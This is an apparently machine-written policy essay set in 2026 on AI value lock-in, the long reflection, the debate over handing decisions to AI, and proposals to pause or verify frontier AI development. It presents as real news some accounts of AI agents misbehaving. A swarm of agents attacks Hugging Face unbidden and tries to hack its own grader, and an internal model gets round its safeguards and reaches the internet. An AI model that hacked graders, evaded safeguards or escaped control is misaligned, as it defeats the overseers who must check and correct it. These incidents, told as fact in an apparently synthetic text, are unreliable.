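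If developers build advanced AI only because rivals would build it anyway, and not for money, they should welcome rules that bind everyone. The evidence that they do is mixed. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours binding rules. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic used arguments for minimal intervention against SB 1047, a fairly modest safety bill in California. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has since proposed a bill that would apply only to harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company risks almost nothing by asking for regulation in general, so its position on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

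## Should humanity settle its values before building?

Suppose one of the companies solves alignment and builds a superintelligence that does whatever its makers intend. This would avoid the disaster that Hubinger and Coxon warn about, but somebody would still have to decide who instructs the system and what that person ought to want.

### Aligned to whom?

Obedience doesn't make a very powerful system safe, since it might obey a doomsday cult. In his 2025 essay *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen imagines a cultist asking such a system for a deadly virus. One real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found that the group had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, largely because its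 members weren't very good at making and using weapons, and a superintelligence could provide the skill they lacked.

A developer can train its system to refuse to help the cultist. Nielsen doubts this protection would last, because armies and open-source programmers would each draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in a different place. Extra training can also undo the protection cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of it made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. Nielsen concludes that the basic danger is the power these systems confer, whoever ends up with it. He thinks alignment research may even add to the danger by making superintelligence easier to develop commercially.

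That last step is debatable. Nielsen accepts that a superintelligence might escape control, so alignment is still necessary even if it isn't enough. The system's makers could also align it to a principle, such as never helping anyone develop a technology that human institutions can't cope with. But it would then overrule its users, and perhaps its owners, because of values that somebody chose for it.

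Companies currently choose the values their AI is meant to have. Anthropic's "constitution" sets these out for its Claude models, and the company once worked with a nonprofit to convene about 1,000 Americans to help update it. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) calls this kind of exercise little more than market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers and doesn't ask whether it should build AGI at all. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could have input into the constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. Consulting more people would be fairer, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

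### A mistake that nobody can undo

Value lock-in happens when one set of values gains control of the future in a way that nobody can later correct.

In the Church of England's marriage service of 1662, the bride promised to obey and serve her husband. Most people in England then, probably including most women, thought that wives owed their husbands obedience, and the law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. Few people in England would defend either today. But if someone in 1662 had asked the whole country what values to give a superintelligence, the answer would almost certainly have included a wife's duty to obey.

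People abandoned this view because reformers argued against it for generations, and because children grew up with slightly different assumptions from their parents. A superintelligence that served the values of 1662 could have stopped that process, because it wouldn't have died or lost an election, and it could have answered every reformer with a cleverer argument for obedience. Present values probably contain serious errors too, although people disagree about what they are. A system that perfectly served today's majority could make those errors permanent.

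The case for caution doesn't depend on moral truth. In the comments on Dai (2026), *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader argues that moral questions have no true answers, because morality is just our name for rules that helped tribes survive. But another commenter describes a teenager who wants to be a doctor because it would make their parents proud, trains for more than ten years and finds out in the first month that they hate the job. The teenager didn't get any moral fact wrong, but would still have been glad of a chance to change course.

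The same commenter suggests not pursuing any one set of values too hard, and starting with changes that almost nobody thinks are wrong, such as ending poverty. This seems sensible, but the AI would still need limits. The commenter raises the idea of basing them on what humanity valued in 2026, but admits that earlier civilisations could have used the same method to lock in the obedience of wives.

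### Powerful and immature

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) presents this as a problem of timing. A passage reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us* says that humanity's wisdom lags dangerously behind its power, and that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. Ord therefore compares humanity to an adolescent. Most teenagers survive their bad decisions and learn from them, but unlike humanity, they have adults around them.

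Ord proposes judging humanity's character as one might judge a person's, by what he calls civilisational virtues. These include prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion and stewardship. He thinks our treatment of animals and the environment may show that we lack the last two. He illustrates patience with the writer Stewart Brand's observation that environmental problems needed focused effort over one to three decades, and that the solutions sometimes take centuries. People thought the problems were unsolvable, Brand said, because nobody could solve them in a year or two.

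A civilisation can be patient even if most of its members aren't. Sandberg describes a patient civilisation as one that makes long-range plans because it understands its situation, and can restrain its members' short-term impulses. On most accounts of virtue, the reasons matter as well as the result, so if a chip shortage delayed superintelligence by ten years, humanity would be lucky but not patient.

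Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same metaphor and finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. But he calls this rite of passage inevitable, while Ord thinks humanity could put off the most dangerous step until it has grown up.

### The long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. In the second stage, the long reflection, humanity would work out what is worth doing with the future before taking any irreversible step, such as settling the galaxy. Ord suggests in his book that this might take centuries or more. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda's estimate of "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested a million. On the impersonal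 view, even a million years is a small part of the time available.

In a reply to Dai, Ord describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved people's moral views over thousands of years. He wouldn't give it a formal structure, because a badly designed one could become a trap. He always meant it to happen before superintelligence, with narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, helping people think.

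A calculation shows why security has to come first. Suppose a superintelligence will permanently lock in whatever values people have when they launch it, and the launch is otherwise safe. Suppose also that today's values have a 50% chance of containing a disastrous error, and that a century of reflection would lower this to 40% and a thousand years to 20%. These percentages are invented. The table gives the chance that humanity survives the wait and then locks in good values, under each of the two background hazards from the earlier discussion of launch dates.

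| Length of reflection | Chance of a disastrous error | Good outcome, 0.1% yearly hazard | Good outcome, natural hazards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 years | 20% | 29% | 80% |

At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a century of reflection is barely worth the risk, and a thousand years is much worse than no reflection. If only asteroids and other natural dangers remain, the longest reflection is easily the best. People alive today would not benefit from a launch a thousand years from now, so on the person-affecting view there is little reason to wait that long.

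Dai doubts that humanity mainly needs more time to think. In Dai's view, people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Much of what they do is compete for status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. Dai therefore prefers the term "long self-correction", and warns that the correction might fail. Dai also questions Ord's order of events. A flawed humanity that had removed every other danger could still reason its way to a terrible conclusion, or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence, so it wouldn't be secure until most of the correction was over. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. The last three thousand years offer some support for this, but nobody in that time could make a mistake permanent for the whole species.

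### Who would enforce it, and when would it end?

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known attack on the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he thinks practically irreversible changes happen all the time, through many small choices that push in the same direction. For example, nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car, and undoing it now would be very expensive. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

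Ord calls this a straw man. Neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning every new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only a few radical steps, such as building superintelligence and spreading through the galaxy, and only until humanity found a low-risk way to take them.

This is a good answer to much of the objection, since a few giant computing projects are far easier to stop than social change. It is less convincing if the restriction has to last thousands of years. Computing power has been getting cheaper for decades, and a system that now needs an enormous data centre may one day need only ordinary equipment. Whoever enforced the restriction would then have to watch many more people, and Ord's narrow version could gradually turn into the regime that Hanson fears.

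Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of moral discussion might come to see it as ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block that forever. Ord's proposal avoids the veto by having no formal structure, but then nobody has clear authority to declare the reflection finished, or to stop an impatient country from doing so on its own.

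The reflection could also freeze the views it is supposed to improve. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. One of Dai's commenters attributes most moral progress to technology, which gave people more time to think and made slaves less useful to the rich. Ord's version would keep most invention going, so the objection is stronger against stricter versions.

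In the discussion of Hanson's post, one defender argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction. Hanson instead compared it with the "Age of Em", a future he has written about in which copies of human minds run on computers and compete for work. He would choose that future, unrestricted, over an endless reflection. Another participant said this was because Hanson doesn't care whether the future is good by present human values. Hanson replied that he does have values, and that the Age of Em probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. So people who disagree about values will also disagree about how much to give up for a chance to settle them.

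### Asking a wiser adviser

If humans need centuries to improve their values, AI might help them do it faster. An AI adviser could point out where someone's principles conflict, present an opponent's view better than the opponent can, or work out what a principle would mean in cases nobody has considered. On this view, humanity should build AI first, at least up to a point, because AI will help it reason better about values.

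If a village in 1662 asked such an adviser about marriage, the adviser might reply that wives have no duty to obey their husbands. The villagers might think it was faulty and adjust it until it agreed with them, much as engineers now retrain a model whose answers they find immoral. The adviser could then never correct them. But if they always deferred to the adviser when they disagreed, a faulty or dishonest one could talk them into anything.

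One of Dai's commenters illustrates the problem with arithmetic. Suppose you have to break a huge number into its prime factors, and after a century of computing you have found only 2 and 7. Someone who knows more tells you another factor, and you learn something when you divide and find that it works. Then the same person hypnotises you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and that also feels like learning. You can catch the trick by dividing again, but there is no such check on a claim about how to live.

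Another commenter replied that the comparison fails because a number's factors don't depend on what anyone thinks, while the right answer in ethics may be whatever a person reaches by a process they endorse. The answer would then depend on which process they choose, and small differences could matter a great deal. For example, someone who read Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might end up with different values from someone who read them in the opposite order.

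People could partly protect themselves by accepting only conclusions whose reasons they understand, consulting several advisers built by different companies, and waiting before acting on advice that surprises them. None of this is reliable against an adviser that is much better at persuasion than they are. It is also dangerous for everyone to ask the same few systems, because much moral progress seems to have come from many people with different blind spots correcting one another. A handful of similar AI models could give everyone the same blind spots.

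In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, Palfrey (2026) objects to any reliance on AI for such judgements. He says AI is best at recognising patterns and can't decide which questions are worth asking or which outcomes are worth pursuing. That claim may not remain true, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026, but his point about democracy doesn't depend on it. Democracy relies on citizens being able to compare proposals and reach their own conclusions, and they could lose that ability by relying on AI, even if its advice were excellent.

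### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether superintelligent AI should make decisions itself rather than only advise. Dean Ball, who heads "strategic futures" at OpenAI, had already told an audience at Harvard that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people in the industry agree this is inevitable but don't all think it is good.

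On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He thought the industry would have to leave its "default path" to avoid one. In a report by Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of this but complained that Wang didn't say what the alternative was or say that Meta would slow down. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for all future control and agency would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

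Three days after Wang's post, Axios connected these remarks to Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some of the company's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. For example, they argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

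Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Amodei. In February Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their own judgement of what to reward, perhaps derived from human values. The article included his view that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and a statement from Anthropic that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

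Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he rejects AI governing society but has mixed views on AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He wrote that people shouldn't give up self-determination to autocrats, even if autocrats decided faster or better than democracies, and that the same goes for rule by AI. In the full post, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he added that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its models run autonomous weapons, and he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

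The two accounts are compatible, because Mills was mostly describing what some employees think and Amodei was stating his own position. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and says Amodei's reply matches his other public statements. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also disavowed a handover. The rivals had commercial reasons to look like defenders of humanity, and Amodei had reasons to play down an unpopular idea.

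Self-driving cars are a good argument for letting AI carry out tasks when people agree on what they want. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, and anyone can count them. Nobody has a similar measure for how to divide an economy's wealth or how much liberty to give up for safety. A city can also remove the cars if they turn out badly, but people might be unable to take power back from a superintelligence.

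Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is harder to maintain than it looks. If AI drafts every budget and court ruling, and nearly always does it better than officials could, they may end up only signing the drafts. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People would still hold every office, but they couldn't judge what they were approving. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that did so have succeeded.

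Some people would welcome a deliberate handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever determine that. The villagers of 1662 would have been satisfied only with an AI that kept wives obedient. Others see a handover as the least bad outcome left. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by AI wasn't the future he preferred, but was much better than everyone dying.

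Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no good alternative to offer. In his view, every plan for superintelligence amounts to a handover, leads to something worse or would soon fall apart, and the only exception he knows of is not building it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful that people could stay in charge by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor and restrain the others. But he expects this to fail on the current path, because it would need a cap on how fast AI improves and he doesn't know of a good way to set or enforce one.

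## Could the competitors stop or slow down together?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. In September he wrote that the industry must slow down, and within hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI said they agreed. People claimed that nobody can hold back a technology long before AI existed, and several past attempts at restraint help to test that claim.

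### When people have held back

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows they all did. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous work. By 1978 bacteria were making human insulin, so the delay set the research back very little.

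The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, had to overcome large commercial interests. Refrigerators and spray cans worldwide contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation until 1986. It changed its position partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Some producers cheated anyway. Illegal factories are easy to hide, but they release gas that anyone can detect by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

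Restraint over human germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on, depends mostly on national laws and scientific opinion. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos, although most experts thought it was far too early to try this. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. No rush of imitators followed, though American start-ups were raising money for embryo editing by 2025. One optimist was enough to break the norm, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, but the damage stayed small because an edited child, unlike an AI model, can't be copied around the world within hours.

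The closest parallel to superintelligence may be mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating bacteria from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, because immune systems might not recognise the mirror bacteria. Some of these scientists had been working towards making them and stopped. They acted on a theoretical danger, as opponents of superintelligence want AI researchers to do. But mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and nobody was earning billions from early versions.

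The worst failure involved germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest such programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The treaty provided for no inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, once the programme's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969.

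So people can sometimes hold a technology back. Restraint mostly worked when the people able to do the work agreed that it was dangerous, when they gave up little by stopping, and when others could see a violation in time to respond. Advanced AI would be hard to give up because companies and armies expect so much from it. Nuclear weapons show that restraint is possible even when a technology has military value. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. However, the leading powers negotiated limits on the spread of nuclear weapons only after building their own, while AI developers would have to stop before anyone had built the technology they want.

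### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's plan *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, argues that democratic governments should make decisions about the pace of AI, rather than any one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published two days later, calls for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

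OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are compatible, although Daily Sabah described OpenAI's as a different approach. OpenAI was discussing who should decide, while Anthropic was discussing what would make a decision to stop possible. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 8 June 2026) supported an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier AI when needed. It also named an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, so the company was proposing a way to slow AI research while working hard to speed it up.

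OpenAI's plan for government also has a gap. A federal agency would test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and if the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. A government that can't refuse permission has little control over the pace. Business Standard reports that Amodei went further in June, asking for mandatory testing and for government power to restrict dangerous deployments. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

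*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI was drastically speeding up its own development. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

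Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and speed limits, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports more qualified support from Musk, who thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which depends on models that companies use internally.

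In the same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say the pause had "a real competitive cost" and complain of having to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The pause is good evidence that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, but weaker evidence that rivals can stop together, since no agreement obliged any other company to stop.

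In a second essay published the same day, Amodei said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the expensive stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

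The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than 14 days, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days delays the work by W × (1 − 1/g) days. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more powerful models.

| Length of wait | Setback if the new model makes research 20% faster | Setback if it doubles the speed |
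|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The wait slows research more when each model contributes more to the next, which is useful. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. But two days per model is too short to slow research much, so it is closer to a trial of the idea.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

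Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before its June call. In September, TheWrap quoted the analyst Carolina Milanesi as saying that "the lab that sells itself on safety has to say something". A slowdown would also lower investors' expectations and spare the leading companies some expensive training. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favour it.

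The timing only partly supports these suspicions. Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market on 19 November when it announced the six-week delay eleven days later. Altman responded to the safety concerns of September by postponing OpenAI's listing. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and privately, whereas the argument over AI is happening in public.

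The programmer Jeremy Howard made a sharper criticism, which Willison (2026) quotes. Howard argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it could stop using its top model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. It still could, because a rival could use Anthropic's model to build a better one. But Howard was right that a company asks for a lot of trust when it restricts other people's use of its best model while using it for its own research. The 14-day wait is a small concession to this point.

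Competitors who agree to slow down may also break American antitrust law, which forbids them to restrain trade together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and left such judgements to Congress. AI companies can probably share safety tests without much trouble, but an agreement to delay better products looks more like the engineers' ban. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Altman welcomes federal standards, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

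Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, would lose sales under any serious limit on computing power. It has campaigned against export restrictions, and in August 2025 it argued that building "kill switches" into chips would be a gift to hackers. That is a reasonable objection to a remote off switch, which an enemy might learn to use, but a much weaker one to chips that only report their location. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had itself developed optional software that does roughly that.

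### Washington and Beijing

President Trump dismissed Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins with AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each developer promised to monitor its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the safeguards, and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement is voluntary and sets up no common auditor or testing method. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text says it may later make sense to make these steps law.

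The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, and American companies can't slow down much on their own without risking their lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he also estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A delay that long would use up the American lead unless China slowed down too or the lead grew.

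Amodei wants to increase America's lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training cheap models on the answers of American ones. This makes it harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly.

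Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The first of those treaties came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. China hasn't caught up in AI, so Washington has reason to prefer a limit on how fast both countries improve, which would keep China behind. Beijing has reason to prefer that both stop at the same level of capability, because China could then catch up.

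Amodei suggests starting with easier agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then moving to common tests before release. Governments have taken at least one small step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) praises the White House for work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit what either side builds, but it would let each contact the other if a swarm of AI agents escaped control.

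### What inspectors would have to check

Anthropic thinks cheating on an AI agreement would be much harder to detect than cheating on earlier arms control agreements. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many ordinary uses. A country that secretly carried on while others stopped could take the lead.

The chips are the easiest part to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could record each chip when it left the factory and later check where it was. They would miss some chips already sold or smuggled, and the method would work less well as China learned to make more of its own.

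Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can see them. Their scale therefore helps anyone monitoring a slowdown, although Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* presents it as a complication. Satellite images can't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, and the same building could switch from one to the other within a day.

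In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the training it had declared. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of that training and see whether the snapshots matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. For example, suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, and the test always works, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is

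1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the forbidden run needs only 0.1% of the chips, the inspectors' chance of detecting it falls to 26%. If it uses chips the country never declared, the chance is zero no matter how many declared chips they check.

Research is even harder to monitor. A missile designer eventually has to build and test the missile, which can be photographed, but finding a way to train the same model with half the computing power leaves no such visible evidence. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits or restrict research as well. Testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power, though, so this kind of progress should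 slow when the large data centres stop.

People on site can see what satellites miss. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic cites as a precedent, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, checking what came through the gate. Amodei's evaluators would work inside the labs, watching experiments and asking staff about them. This should work fairly well for companies that cooperate, although METR's experience with redactions at Anthropic shows how much even a willing company may keep from the public. A secret government laboratory wouldn't let evaluators in at all, and other countries might have to hope that a defector like Pasechnik would reveal its work.

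An agreement can work even if inspectors miss some violations. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze thought verification was good enough if one side could detect a significant violation in time to deny the other any benefit. Someone with a few hundred hidden chips might gain very little for several years. If the other developers could find out within a few months and restart, cheating would be much less tempting. An agreement becomes harder to keep as AI progress speeds up, because a cheater can gain more in the same few months.

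### Pause, licence or ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were so limited that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and hack computers, so researchers would learn more from a pause of the same length. But a pause with a fixed end date may end before the systems are safe. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

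Capability thresholds replace the date with a test. OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, and they would first have to show that people can monitor what the model is doing. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one in two gives a perplexity of 2.

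Perplexity is hard to game by training for a particular exam, but UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits companies calculate it differently. The score also depends on which text is used in the test. Much of a model's skill as an agent comes from later training by trial and error, which can make it far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

Someone also has to enforce the thresholds. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator set them and block the training, internal use or release of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. This would effectively be a licence, like those for drugs and reactors. OpenAI's November essay describes no role for government and no penalty for a company that ignores the limits.

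Advocates of prohibition think no regulator could safely grant such a licence today. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should be allowed to have even nine of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research into more efficient AI should be illegal. They would have countries destroy a rogue data centre by force if nothing else worked. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years and banning some steps towards it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to prohibit superintelligence permanently.

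Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares can easily give an answer to the first reason, but only to people who accept their estimate of the risk. If any superintelligence built with current methods kills everyone, it doesn't matter who builds it, and an authoritarian government has as much to fear from it as a democratic one.

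A ban that ends when scientists agree the work is safe amounts to licensing with a test that nobody can pass yet. The most important difference is how far developers may go before the test. Amodei would let them keep making their systems more capable until they reach the next threshold, while Yudkowsky and Soares would stop them far below it, because they don't trust anyone to recognise the dangerous level before reaching it. Their rule is also simpler to check, since an inspector can count chips without judging whether a safeguard is good enough. But it takes much more away from people, so more people would try to evade it.

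### How a pause can backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists ways a pause can go wrong and warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good. The most obvious danger is that careful developers obey and reckless ones carry on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a pause. A pause that everyone keeps would lower it to 12%, but one that a reckless developer exploits would raise it to 30%. If p is the chance that everyone complies, the pause makes the world safer only if

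12p + 30(1 − p) < 20, which means p > 56%.

Now suppose inspectors catch violations quickly, so that the others can restart before the cheater gets far ahead and the risk rises only to 22%. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of compliance is above 20%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about a pause, and why Anthropic emphasizes verification so much.

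A pause might also be followed by a much bigger jump in capability than anyone has experience handling. If developers stop training large models but factories keep making chips, and the stock of chips doubles every year, then after a two-year pause four times as much computing power will be available to train the next model. An agreement can reduce this danger by limiting chips as well, and by raising the limits gradually at the end.

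If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop again when it would do more good. A company that expects a pause may rush to finish its next model before it starts. And if the government enforces a pause by taking over the leading projects, the work may continue in secret under military control, with fewer outsiders able to check it.

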